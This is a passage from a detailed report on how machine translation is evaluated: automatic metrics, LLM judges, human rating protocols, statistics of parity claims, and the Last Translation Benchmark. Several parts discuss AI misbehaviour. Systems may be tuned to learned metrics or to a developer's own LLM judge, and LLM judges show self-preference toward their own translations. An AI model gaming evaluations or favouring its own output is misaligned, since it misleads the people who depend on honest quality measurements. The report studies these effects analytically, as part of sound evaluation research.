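All three learned metrics score Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while both judges score Gemini higher, one of them only slightly. Combining five metrics gave less protection than it seems to, because the learned ones were trained on much the same human ratings and tend to agree. The split is wider in Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. Part of that gap may instead come from many systems writing Modern Standard Arabic rather than the Egyptian dialect, which a learned metric may not penalise.

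The exception was Bhojpuri, an Indian language for which the organisers didn't trust learned metrics and used only a variant of chrF. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35. It may be weak in Bhojpuri, but a system tuned to learned metrics would also show this pattern. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) evaluated Tencent's translation models of that year using metrics closely related to two of the three learned ones. It acknowledged that such metrics can be unreliable for some features of translation.

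Tuning systems to a metric also makes that metric look worse in meta-evaluation. Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level test using only systems that had probably not been tuned, mostly general LLMs and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. Few developers still tune to chrF, which may be one reason this crude metric has held up well.

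### Judges that score their own translations

An LLM judge may favour translations from its own model or a close relative, a bias known as self-preference. If a model misreads a sentence when translating, it will probably misread it the same way when judging and miss the error. It may also give higher scores to wording that it would have produced itself. One WMT25 entry, UvA-MT, used the same model to translate and to evaluate, and based each translation's score on the probability that the model assigned to its words. The entry's system-level agreement with people was 0.466, lower than that of the model that was given only the source texts.

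The evidence of self-preference in *Hy-MT3* is mixed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked lower under the other judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests self-preference. But that drop was for translations that DeepSeek produced after writing out some reasoning. When it translated directly, it ranked fifth among comparable systems with itself as a judge and sixth without, which is little sign of favouritism.

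Tencent also ran TransRubric ten times on the translations that its ten annotators had scored. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across the annotators. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be wrong, for example by missing the same omission every time. A fairer comparison would have had each annotator score the same translation twice.

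The accuracy test is more informative. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the ten annotators, only three of whom beat it. With 651 pairs, the random error on each figure is about two points, so TransRubric's exact rank among the top scorers means little. The correct answers came from experts who revised the annotators' scores, which may have raised the annotators' measured accuracy. Still, at 59.9%, TransRubric is not accurate enough for a translator to rely on when choosing between two drafts.

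TransRubric also scored 0.832 in Tencent's own run of the WMT26 meta-evaluation, the highest average Tencent reported. That version used Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 0.830 with the organisers' simpler prompt, so the rubric added almost nothing. For most of the comparisons between translation systems, Tencent used a different version, which used DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges and had reference translations, so the WMT26 result doesn't show how accurate those comparisons are.

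Tencent may also have tuned its translation models to TransRubric, which it built partly to guide their development. On the WMT26 texts, the new model beats its predecessor by 12.6 points according to TransRubric, but by only 5.7 according to the GPT-OSS judge. The GPT-OSS judge generally produces smaller gaps, but it cuts Tencent's gain by more than half, while it cuts Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Microsoft Translator by a little over a third, from 22.7 points to 14.3. Partly tuning the model to TransRubric would produce this pattern, but two comparisons are not enough to establish that Tencent did so.

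### Choosing a metric by purpose

For daily development, a fixed metric that takes very little compute, such as chrF or COMET-22, is usually enough, because the developer is comparing a system with a slightly changed version of itself. Even BLEU is fairly reliable for this comparison if the gain reaches two points. The metric must not be one that the developer also uses as a training reward or to choose among candidate translations. An occasional run with an LLM judge will catch errors that the metric misses.

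An evaluator ranking systems from different developers needs an LLM judge that has done well in a recent meta-evaluation. Two judges from different companies are better than one, ideally companies whose models aren't being ranked. If good references exist, chrF is worth calculating too. A system that leads under the judges but ranks far lower on chrF may have been tuned to score well with LLM judges, or may paraphrase freely, so someone who knows both languages should read a sample of its output. If the leading systems' scores differ by less than the judge's threshold, the evaluator needs human ratings to separate them.

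When translation quality is tracked over several years, repeatability matters more than having the most accurate judge. A company can change or withdraw a commercial LLM, and then nobody can reproduce the old scores. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues left LLM judges out of their 2024 comparison for this reason. chrF, COMET-22 and judges with downloadable weights avoid the problem, as long as the evaluator records the exact version and any prompt. The evaluator should also keep every system's translations, so that a better judge can later rescore all the years and a change of judge isn't mistaken for a change in quality.

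## Collecting human ratings

How much we can trust the human ratings behind automatic scores depends on who the raters were and what instructions they followed. WMT has changed its instructions several times.

### From single scores to marked errors

In the simplest protocol, direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and gives it a score from 0 to 100. *Remedy* (2025) describes these raters as crowd workers, people paid to do short online tasks. Raters don't give reasons for their scores, so the organisers can't tell whether a rater who gave a 70 found a mistranslation, disliked the style or barely read the text.

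In MQM, raters name the type of each error (omission, grammar, register and so on) and call it minor or major. They don't give an overall score, which a formula calculates by adding up the penalties. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard weights, which come from a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. A perfect translation scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

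Sorting errors into types takes time, and raters often disagree about the types, so ESA skips this step. Raters still mark errors as minor or major, but then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. WMT introduced ESA in its main task in 2024, though it still used MQM for two language pairs in 2025.

MQM and ESA can rank the same translations in opposite orders. Take a short French paragraph: *Le médecin n'a pas exclu une opération. Il reverra la patiente lundi. D'ici là, elle doit se reposer et éviter de conduire.* Suppose two systems translate it like this:

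- A: The doctor has ruled out an operation. He will see the patient again on Monday. Until then, she should rest and avoid driving.
- B: The doctor did not exclude an operation. He will re-see the patient at Monday. Until there, she must repose herself and avoid to drive

| | Errors | MQM penalty | Plausible ESA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 major ("has ruled out") | 5.0 | 35 |
| B | 6 minor, 1 punctuation | 6.1 | 65 |

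A scores higher under MQM because B's six small errors add up to more than A's one large error. An ESA rater can decide that reversing the doctor's opinion spoils the whole paragraph in A, while B is only painful to read. That freedom also makes ESA scores less predictable. For example, a lenient rater might give A a score of 60.

WMT still needs a formula to compute a score when automatic evaluators only mark errors. The WMT26 (2026) error-marking task starts from 100 and subtracts 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. Translation A would get 90 and translation B would get 82.5.

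### Contrastive ESA

Ordinary ESA shows raters one translation at a time. To compare ten systems, they have to read the same source ten times, and they may notice an error in the seventh translation that they overlooked in the second. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) instead puts several translations of a document side by side. Raters mark the errors in each translation and score each one separately. WMT also showed translations side by side as late as 2016, but it asked raters to rank them. A ranking shows which system is best but not whether all of them have improved.

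The new protocol also has a more detailed scale, with scores in steps of 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 85–100 | Complete meaning, natural wording, little or no proofreading needed |
| 65–80 | Minor inaccuracies or awkwardness, light proofreading needed |
| 45–60 | Main ideas come across, substantial revision needed |
| 25–40 | Message confused, major rewrite needed |
| 0–20 | Unusable without a new translation |

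The researchers tested the protocol on only one language pair, English–Japanese, using 97 segments from the WMT25 test. The raters were professional translators. The paper doesn't report how many took part, though it lists six answers to a question about how many translations they could handle at once.

A first, small experiment compared ordinary ESA with the new instructions. Both versions showed raters one translation at a time. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4 with the new instructions. Raters also marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8, but took 167 seconds per segment instead of 151.

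The second experiment used the new instructions throughout and varied how many translations appeared on the screen. It covered nine systems and one human translation:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between raters | Errors marked per segment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
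| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend three translations, which cut the time by 31% and gave the best agreement between raters. For ten systems and 384 segments, that would reduce the work from 83 hours to 57. The saving over ordinary ESA is probably smaller, because the new instructions took 11% longer in the first experiment. If both results hold elsewhere, the net saving is about 24%.

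Raters also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly. They agreed with one another more closely, but weren't clearly more consistent when they rated the same translation twice.

### How WMT26 divided its ratings

WMT26 used contrastive ESA and also changed how many ratings each system received. In earlier years, the organisers used automatic scores, despite their faults, to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. The WMT26 (2026) plan was for people to rate every main entry unless its output was plainly broken, but to rate weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on.

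Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe several ways to do this. One of the simplest works as follows:

1. Raters score every system on the same few segments, five in the researchers' simulations.
2. The software ranks the systems by their average scores so far.
3. It draws the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank.
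4. A rater scores that system on the next segment it hasn't yet had, and the software updates the ranking.

With 20 systems, the leader gets about 28% of the ratings, the tenth-ranked system 2.8% and the last 1.4%. If the ratings were split equally, each would get 5%. Every system always has some chance of being rated, so one that had bad luck at the start can recover.

The researchers simulated this on ratings from 37 earlier WMT evaluations. They measured how well the resulting ranking matched the full one, giving most weight to the top places. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average over many budgets was 0.951 with this rule, a modest gain over 0.924 with equal shares. WMT26 used some form of dynamic sampling, but the paper doesn't specify which rule.

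If uneven sampling means that raters score systems on different segments, the raw averages are misleading. Suppose A scores 90 on an easy segment and 70 on a hard one, and raters have scored B only on the hard one, where it gets 72. A's average is 80 and B's is 72, although B did better on the only segment they share. To correct for this, the researchers estimate a quality for each system and a difficulty for each segment, and use them to fill in the missing scores. In this example, A scored 20 points higher on the easy segment, so B's missing score is estimated at 92 and its average becomes 82.

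### Who should rate

A rater has to understand the source well enough to notice when a fluent translation is wrong. For their own MQM ratings, Almaghout and colleagues required raters to be fluent in the source language and have native-level command of the target language. They accepted linguists for rare languages where they couldn't find professional raters. *Remedy*, citing Freitag and colleagues, warns that crowd ratings may lack the nuance and precision of MQM. It counts ESA among crowdsourced ratings, but WMT used professionals for ESA in 2024 and 2025.

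Ratings from different groups of professionals are not always comparable. In the *Contrastive ESA* experiments, two groups of professionals rated English–Japanese translations one at a time under identical instructions. One group spent 167 seconds and marked 3.5 errors per segment, while the other spent 78 seconds and marked 1.9. The second group saw a different mix of systems, which explains part of the difference, but *Contrastive ESA* also attributes it to the raters themselves.

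Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between raters much more widely, using WMT ratings from 2023 and 2025 and their own ratings of web texts in 70 language pairs. Their main measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Researchers often want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. In the 2025 ESA ratings, almost every combination of language and type of text scored below that.

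Alpha can be low even when raters are careful. If all the translations deserve between 85 and 100, ordinary differences in strictness can hide the real differences in quality. In Egyptian Arabic, by contrast, alpha was above 0.90, mostly because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, which the raters could easily spot and, as instructed, gave a zero.

The study also tested whether LLMs could replace human raters. The four models gave those Arabic translations high scores despite instructions to give zero. Across 44 combinations of language and type of text, people agreed with each other significantly better than with a model in 20 to 32 cases, depending on the model, and significantly worse in only 3 to 8. A model can still help to check the raters. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round of human ratings than with the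 other, which suggests a problem with one of the rounds.

### Whether raters still find the errors

Raters still find errors in strong translations, but two raters rarely mark the same errors. Kanojia and colleagues report that WMT26 raters marked about 1.2 errors per segment even in translations that people had written from scratch.

Almaghout and colleagues compared the errors that two people marked in the same WMT25 translation, and counted a match if the marked passages shared at least one character. Agreement was 0.45 on the F1 scale, where 1 means every error had a match. It fell to 0.32 when both people had to call the error major and 0.23 when both had to call it minor. As systems improve, more of the difference between them lies in minor errors, which raters agree on least.

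Raters also disagree about which translations have no errors. Agreement was 0.47 for the 2025 ESA ratings and only 0.10 for the 2023 MQM ratings. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that long segments are part of the cause, since a rater can nearly always find some imperfection in several sentences.

Raters disagree partly because they judge the severity of the same error differently. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Wang, Arnoult and Kamran, 2026) gives an example in which a Chinese sentence describes a woman as the person in charge of a project, and the translation reads "She is responsible for this project." The example counts this as a major error and subtracts 5 points. A rater who considered it a slight loss of precision would subtract 1.

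But people also miss errors. In the same study, GPT-4o marked "The battery is working" as wrong because the Chinese means that the battery is in use. Wang and colleagues agreed that this was an error, and found that LLMs often caught subtle errors that human raters had missed. Almaghout and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ESA raters marked 1.6 errors per segment when software suggested errors in advance, compared with 0.5 without suggestions. Some raters may have accepted suggestions too readily, but the extra errors were probably not all false.

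An evaluator can treat one rater's list as a sample of the errors, not a complete count. Having a second person independently rate part of the test is useful, as is showing each rater a few translations twice. Large differences between the ratings then reveal a problem with the raters or the instructions before anyone uses the scores.

### How many segments and raters

Ratings this noisy can still separate two systems if there are enough of them. Suppose systems A and B translate the same 384 segments and average 84 and 81. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each segment and calculates the standard deviation of the differences. The WMT26 comparisons in Kanojia and colleagues' paper imply a value of about 23 points, which gives:

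standard error = 23 / √384 = 1.17

95% confidence interval = 3 ± 1.96 × 1.17 = 0.7 to 5.3

The interval doesn't include zero, so A is probably better, but its true lead could be anywhere from less than one point to more than five. If raters had scored A and B on different segments, the interval would be wider, because one system might have had easier texts. With a standard deviation of 27 points for each system's scores, the interval would run from −0.8 to 6.8, and the evaluator couldn't tell which system was better.

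Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of segments. Kanojia and colleagues compared their own entry with six strong systems. On 70 English–Chinese segments, it trailed them by 11.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 16.7. On 691 English–Japanese segments, about ten times as many, it trailed by 9.5 points, and the interval was about a third as wide, from 8.0 to 11.3.

Before collecting ratings, an evaluator can estimate how many segments are needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points:

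number of segments = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / *d*²

| True difference | Segments needed | Rating time for two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 170 | 5 hours |
| 3 points | 460 | 14 hours |
| 2 points | 1,040 | 31 hours |
| 1 point | 4,150 | 124 hours |

The times assume one rating per translation and 54 seconds per rating, the speed when three translations are on the screen. The formula also treats segments as independent, so a test made of long documents needs more segments.

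An evaluator who can afford twice as many ratings can either have each segment rated a second time or add new segments. Suppose a single rating is typically off by 15 points, close to the spread that Tencent found among its ten annotators. A second rating of each of the 384 segments would narrow the interval from ±2.3 points to ±1.7. Rating 384 new segments instead would narrow it to ±1.6, because new segments also average out the differences between texts. Second ratings are still worth buying for a small part of the test, since they show how much raters disagree.

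The segments should go to many raters, so that no one person's habits strongly affect the scores. The WMT26 ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed came from 383 people, none of whom supplied more than 3.8% of the total.

### Why the same score can mean different things

A confidence interval covers the random error within one evaluation but not changes in the scale from one evaluation to the next, which can be larger than the gains an evaluator wants to measure.

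In the second *Contrastive ESA* experiment, the systems, texts and instructions stayed the same, but the average score was 72.9 with one translation on the screen and 79.7 with two. The score of Laniqo, the weakest system, rose from 58.0 to 68.7. The strongest systems stayed at the top and Laniqo at the bottom, so the layout matters little for choosing the best system. But if an evaluator had used the first layout one year and the second the next, the average score would have risen by nearly seven points even though no system had changed.

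New descriptions of the scale can have a similar effect. In the older ESA instructions, 66 meant a good translation with small problems with grammar, fluency or consistency, and 100 meant a perfect one. Under the new instructions, a translation that needs little or no proofreading belongs between 85 and 100. A translation with one awkward phrase might reasonably get 75 on the old scale and 90 on the new one.

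In the WMT26 (2026) task on finding error-free translations, a translation must score at least 85 and have no marked errors to pass. The organisers warn against applying that threshold to scores from other sources without checking it first. Garland and Berger nevertheless applied it to ESA ratings from 2023 and 2025 to develop their prompts. Requiring no marked errors makes the mismatch matter less, but the older scale was stricter near the top, so some translations that would pass in 2026 probably failed.

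Counting major errors instead of averaging scores avoids part of the problem. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere compared the 2024 and 2026 texts, but the descriptions on the rating scale had changed between the two rounds. They reported the share of segments with a major error because they expected the change to affect it little. Error counts still depend on how carefully raters read, as the two groups of English–Japanese raters showed.

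Raters' standards can also shift depending on which other translations they see. In the contrastive experiment, a translation typically scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. That effect is small, but the experiment only varied which translations appeared together within one evaluation. If the field improves over two years, raters may come to expect more and give an unchanged system lower scores. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues warn that dynamic sampling could cause the same drift within a single evaluation, because raters see more and more translations from the best systems.

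A system that scores 85 in both 2025 and 2026 may therefore have improved, worsened or stayed the same. To find out which, the evaluator needs raters to score some unchanged systems, known as anchor systems, in both years.

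## Testing whether machines match professional translators

An evaluator can avoid much of the drift between years by having the same raters score professional and machine translations in the same evaluation. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft did this for Chinese–English news and reported the result in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. By their definition, a machine reaches parity if ratings show no significant difference between its translations and a person's. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of single sentences from WMT's 2017 test and gave the best versions of Microsoft's system about the same scores as a professional translation.

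Two re-tests that year reached a different conclusion. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between the machine and human versions. The translators had no significant preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they read whole articles. Some errors are noticeable only in context. For example, Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so an English translation that begins with "He" can look fine until the reader learns that the article is about a woman.

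*Attaining the Unattainable?*, by Toral, Castilho and colleagues, identified two more problems. About half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English. Raters couldn't tell the machine from the human on those sentences, but the human translation was clearly better on sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also told the two apart more reliably than non-experts did.

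Later rounds of WMT addressed all three objections. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used whole documents, original source texts and professional raters, so results in favour of machines are harder to dismiss than they were in 2018.

### A tie is not proof of parity

Microsoft's definition has another weakness that better texts and raters don't fix. An evaluator may find "no significant difference" only because they collected too few ratings. Suppose human translations are on average three points better than a machine's, and the difference varies across segments with a standard deviation of 23 points, as in the WMT26 comparisons. With 50 segments, the margin of error is about 6.4 points, so the evaluator will usually find no significant difference and could announce parity.

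The 2024 English–Russian ratings show how this can happen. In Popov and colleagues' sample, WMT's original scores showed no significant differences among seven of the eight versions, which formed one group. WMT's full set of ratings added only one more group, separating the human translation from the rest. When professionals re-rated the sample more carefully, their scores separated the versions into six groups with ESA and seven with the researchers' own protocol.

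A sounder test makes the evaluator show that any shortfall is small:

1. Before looking at any ratings, choose the largest shortfall that wouldn't matter, say two points.
2. Have the same raters score both translations of the same segments, without knowing which is which.
3. Subtract the human score from the machine score on each segment, and calculate the average difference and its 95% confidence interval.
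4. Claim parity only if the whole interval lies above −2.

If machine and professional translations are equally good, the evaluator needs about 1,040 segments for an 80% chance of passing this test. An evaluation can no longer find parity just because it is small.

### The 2026 ratings

The WMT26 ratings are the most recent large comparison. Kanojia and colleagues analysed 16 language pairs, six of which included human translations. Translators wrote some of these from scratch and produced others by post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft. The translations from scratch ranked first overall. The post-edited translations ranked second when the researchers averaged ratings by document, but eighth, behind six machine systems, when they averaged by segment.

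The overall table doesn't show how far ahead the people were, because raters scored different systems on different texts. An indirect comparison is possible through PseudoRef, Kanojia and colleagues' own entry. They compared it with the human translations on shared segments, and separately with six strong machine systems. The last row below is a weighted average of their figures for the six language pairs that had human translations:

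| | Lead over PseudoRef, by segment | Lead over PseudoRef, by document |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Human, post-edited | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Six strong systems, average | 5.3 | 8.8 |

The strong systems are level with human translators when scored by segment, since a gap of half a point is well within the random error. Human translators lead by roughly 2.5 to 4 points when scored by document. This is a rough estimate, because the rows cover different segments and the best of the six systems may do better than their average.

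Speech probably explains most of the difference between the two columns, since it makes up a much larger share of the documents than of the segments. Translations from scratch averaged 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. On the same segments, PseudoRef averaged 69.2 on speech and 80.2 on everything else. The strongest systems' scores drop less on speech, and the published gaps imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 79 on it across all 16 pairs.

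The translators may have had better information than the machines. For the 2025 test, those working from Czech first used the videos to correct errors in the automatic transcripts, while many machine systems translated the errors. If the 2026 translators did the same, part of their lead comes from hearing what the speaker said. A client who needs subtitles will still get better ones from a human translator, but the result is weaker evidence about translating written text.

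On some written material, even PseudoRef was hard to distinguish from a human translator. It scored 0.3 points higher than translation from scratch in software texts (interval −2.6 to 3.0) and 0.3 points higher than post-editing in news (interval −2.0 to 2.6). The lower end of the news interval just reaches the edge of the two-point margin and that of the software interval falls outside it, but these comparisons had only 437 and 295 segments. Because PseudoRef was weaker than the leading systems, those systems likely match human translators in average quality in these two domains.

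Human raters ranked translation from scratch first, but the LLM judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranked post-editing first and put translation from scratch in the middle of the table. Kim, Park and Kim suggested that the judge might score wording close to the source leniently and penalise a translator's freer choices, which is consistent with the human ratings.

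The raters' error marks support the same conclusion. Raters marked more errors per segment in translations from scratch than in post-edited ones (1.22 against 0.81), but fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). With the usual MQM weights, the penalty would be about 2.4 for translations from scratch and slightly lower, about 2.3, for post-edited ones. Much of the apparent advantage of post-editing may therefore come from counting small departures from the source as errors, although the raters saw the two kinds of translation on different segments.

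### Why a human translation can lose

The 2025 results look worse for human translators. WMT covered 30 language pairs that year and collected human ratings for about half of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 60 systems overall. The top group for each language pair consists of the translations that the ratings can't reliably separate from the best one. The human reference was in that group in only six of 15 pairs, so in the other nine at least one machine system scored significantly higher than the human reference.

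Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the human translation's rank in earlier rounds, using the MQM ratings that WMT gathered for some language pairs:

| Year | Language pair | Rank of human translation | Segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
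| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Professional translations fell in rank after 2023 mostly because machines improved, not because translators got worse. Of the professional translations in the table, the 2024 Spanish one had the smallest share of segments with errors, yet it ranked eighth. The 2022 Chinese one ranked first with errors in 86% of its segments, though raters checked it three times, which tends to turn up more errors. These shares are only roughly comparable because raters and guidelines changed between years.

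A human translation's low rank can also exaggerate the machines' lead. The two German translations came sixth and ninth under MQM in 2024, but raters put both in the top group in that year's main evaluation, which used ESA. Even if ten machine systems and one human were all equally good, the human would come first by chance in only about one test in eleven. A win by the best system is therefore weak evidence that it translates better than the human, unless the evaluator chose that system beforehand or allowed for the number of competitors.

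The quality of a reference translation also depends on whom the organisers hired, how much they paid and how long they allowed. At 2,500 words a day, one person would need nearly four working weeks to translate WMT25's English test into a single language, and a translator in a hurry may skip the final check against the source. For a contract or a published book, a second translator would often revise the work. So a machine that beats an unrevised first draft may not beat the text a careful agency would deliver.

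The 2023 Chinese–English result is the clearest example of a poor reference. Human translations came first that year in the other two pairs in the table, so a bad Chinese–English translation is a more likely explanation than eleven systems overtaking good professionals. The Hebrew–English reference came first, but it was probably machine output edited by a person, so its win may not show what a person can do without a machine.

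An evaluator can reduce these problems by commissioning at least two translations from different professionals, paying for revision, and recording whether anyone used a machine draft. Comparing the translations also shows how much professionals differ. If one scores 88 and another scores 82, a machine that scores 85 is within the professional range but hasn't matched the better translator.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

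WMT's averages can hide texts on which machines fail badly. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark to collect such texts. Its first version contains 3,456 of them in 109 languages, submitted between May and September 2026. About 95% are text only, and they average 20 words.

One example text, to be translated into Czech, is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, refers to a woman, but these nurses must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*. The text comes with a verification rule, a written condition that a correct translation must meet. Here, the translation must not use *sestra* or a similar word that implies a woman.

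Contributors add a text as follows:

1. The contributor writes the source text and a correct translation.
2. Up to ten models translate the text.
3. The contributor reads their translations and writes rules that describe the important errors. There are 1.8 rules per text on average.
4. An LLM checks every translation against each rule. The human translation must pass all the rules, and all but two of the machine translations must fail at least one.
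5. Another contributor who is fluent in both languages reviews the text. The reviewer checks that the errors matter and that an expert with the same input could have avoided them.

A system's score is the percentage of texts on which it passes every rule. This percentage has a clear meaning, unlike an ESA score of 85. The rules also make checking easier for the LLM, which can look for *sestra* even if it would not have inferred that the nurses are men.

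Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the texts, which they chose partly for difficulty. They also gave the translations to generic LLM judges, which saw no rules, and had people rate a smaller sample. The first two columns below average the results of six LLMs:

| Translation | Passes all rules | Generic judges | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 96.5% | 76.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
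| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 83.7 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 16.4% | 78.1 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 13.5% | 80.7 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.7% | 76.1 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 2.3% | 60.1 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41% of the texts, more than any other model. Yet all six generic judges gave it a higher average score than the human translations. Anyone relying on these judges would have concluded that Gemini translated better than people, even though the texts were chosen because machines get them wrong. Newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, weren't among the 29 tested, so 41% is not the current limit.

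### What happened when people saw the rules

Twenty-two bilingual annotators rated translations of 317 texts in 19 language pairs. They used contrastive ESA, first without the rules and then with the rules on the screen. They scored the human translations only 4.4 points higher than Gemini's without the rules, but 22.7 points higher with them.

The annotators may have missed some errors until they read the rules. They may also have noticed some but thought them unimportant, then given them more weight because a rule covered them. In the nurse example, one reader may regard the wrong gender as a serious mistake and another as a slip. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same people always rated without the rules first. Either way, a machine can score close to parity in an ordinary human evaluation on texts where it often makes the error the contributor was looking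 for.

The rules did not change the order in which people ranked the translations. People rated seven versions, including one from a model not shown in the table, which makes 21 pairs. The LLMs checking rules agreed with people on the order of 20 pairs, while the generic judges agreed on about 14. Models also favoured their own translations less when checking rules. For example, Gemma 4's self-preference, which compares the rank a model gives itself with the rank other models give it, fell from 27.7% to 9.0%.

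In another experiment, the researchers showed the translating models the rules, and the models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 13.0%. The models could usually write an acceptable translation but hadn't recognised what the text required.

A rule often reveals the answer, so the 89.8% doesn't measure how well models translate without help. It does suggest that a good briefing can prevent many failures. A client could tell the machine that the nurses are men, or that "babka" in a recipe means a pastry. But somebody has to spot the problem before the translation begins, and that takes much of the skill clients pay a translator for.

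### What the benchmark leaves open

The pass rates don't measure how often machines fail in ordinary use, because contributors chose the texts to defeat them. Contributors made ten attempts on average for each valid submission, so texts that defeat most models are not easy to find even when people look for them. This selection most directly lowers the pass rates of the models that contributors saw on the platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the models without that disadvantage, the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, still had a pass rate of only about 19%.

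The human score isn't a fair measure of professional performance either. The person who wrote the rules also wrote the human translation, and could revise it until it passed. A professional seeing the text for the first time would probably fail some of the rules. The annotators' ratings partly address this, since annotators rated the human translations highest even without the rules, but those translations were still written by people who knew which parts of the text were difficult.

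A fairer comparison would give the source texts to professionals who hadn't seen the rules, allow them a normal amount of time, and check their work the same way as the machines'. If they passed 70%, Gemini's 41% would look much better than it does beside 96.5%. Reviewers did check that an expert could pass, but that doesn't show that most professionals would.

### Which claims the evidence can support

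By late 2026, the evidence supports the claim that machines match professional translators in average quality, but only for some kinds of written text in some language pairs. In 2025, the human translation was in the top group in six language pairs and outside it in nine, so evaluators can't assume that a result for English–German holds for English–Icelandic. They have to test each pair, preferably with more than one human translation.

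Evaluators also have to establish parity separately for each domain. Good results on news and software can hide a weakness in speech, as they did in the WMT26 averages. A company that wants to translate medical leaflets would learn little from even a large and fair test on news about how a system handles drug names or dosages. It needs a test that uses leaflets from its own files and compares the system with professionals who normally translate leaflets.

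Average scores don't measure worst-case quality, because a system with a higher average can also produce more very bad translations. Suppose a human translator scores 85 on every segment, while a machine scores 90 on 95 segments out of 100 and 10 on the other five, for an average of 86. If the bad segments occur at random, 64% of the machine's 20-segment documents will contain at least one. That rate might be acceptable to someone reading social media posts, but not to a hospital.

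PseudoRef had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its median score was 85, but a minority of very poor translations lowered its average to 75.8. Raters scored 15.0% of its segments below 50, compared with 10.8% for human post-editing. Since professionals also make serious errors, a machine's rate of such errors should be compared with theirs rather than with zero.

Measuring the rate of serious errors takes far more text than measuring an average. If raters find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen segments, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a machine that makes serious errors in 2% of segments from a translator who makes them in 1%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 segments from each. WMT25's English set has 384 segments. The Last Translation Benchmark is larger, but its texts are not a random sample, so it can only identify kinds of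 serious error. To estimate how often those errors occur, an evaluator would need thousands of segments from real work, translated by both the machine and professionals, and raters who know what to look for.

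## Putting results from different years on one scale

Measuring progress in machine translation requires evaluations from different years, but comparing their winning scores directly can be very misleading. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. Across seven European language pairs, the best WMT systems of 2007 averaged 41.1 on METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, while the best systems of 2012 averaged 40.1. Judged by these scores alone, translation would appear to have become slightly worse over five years.

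The texts had become harder. When the researchers had one newer system translate both tests, it scored 49.2 on the 2007 texts and 41.1 on the 2012 texts. Allowing for that difference, the 2012 systems were about 7 points better.

If the metric has changed, an evaluator can rescore the old translations with the new one. Changes in the texts or in raters' standards are harder to correct for, because the evaluator needs something that stayed the same in both years.

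### Scoring anchor systems again

An anchor system, which doesn't change between the two tests, provides that fixed point. Say that raters gave these scores:

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
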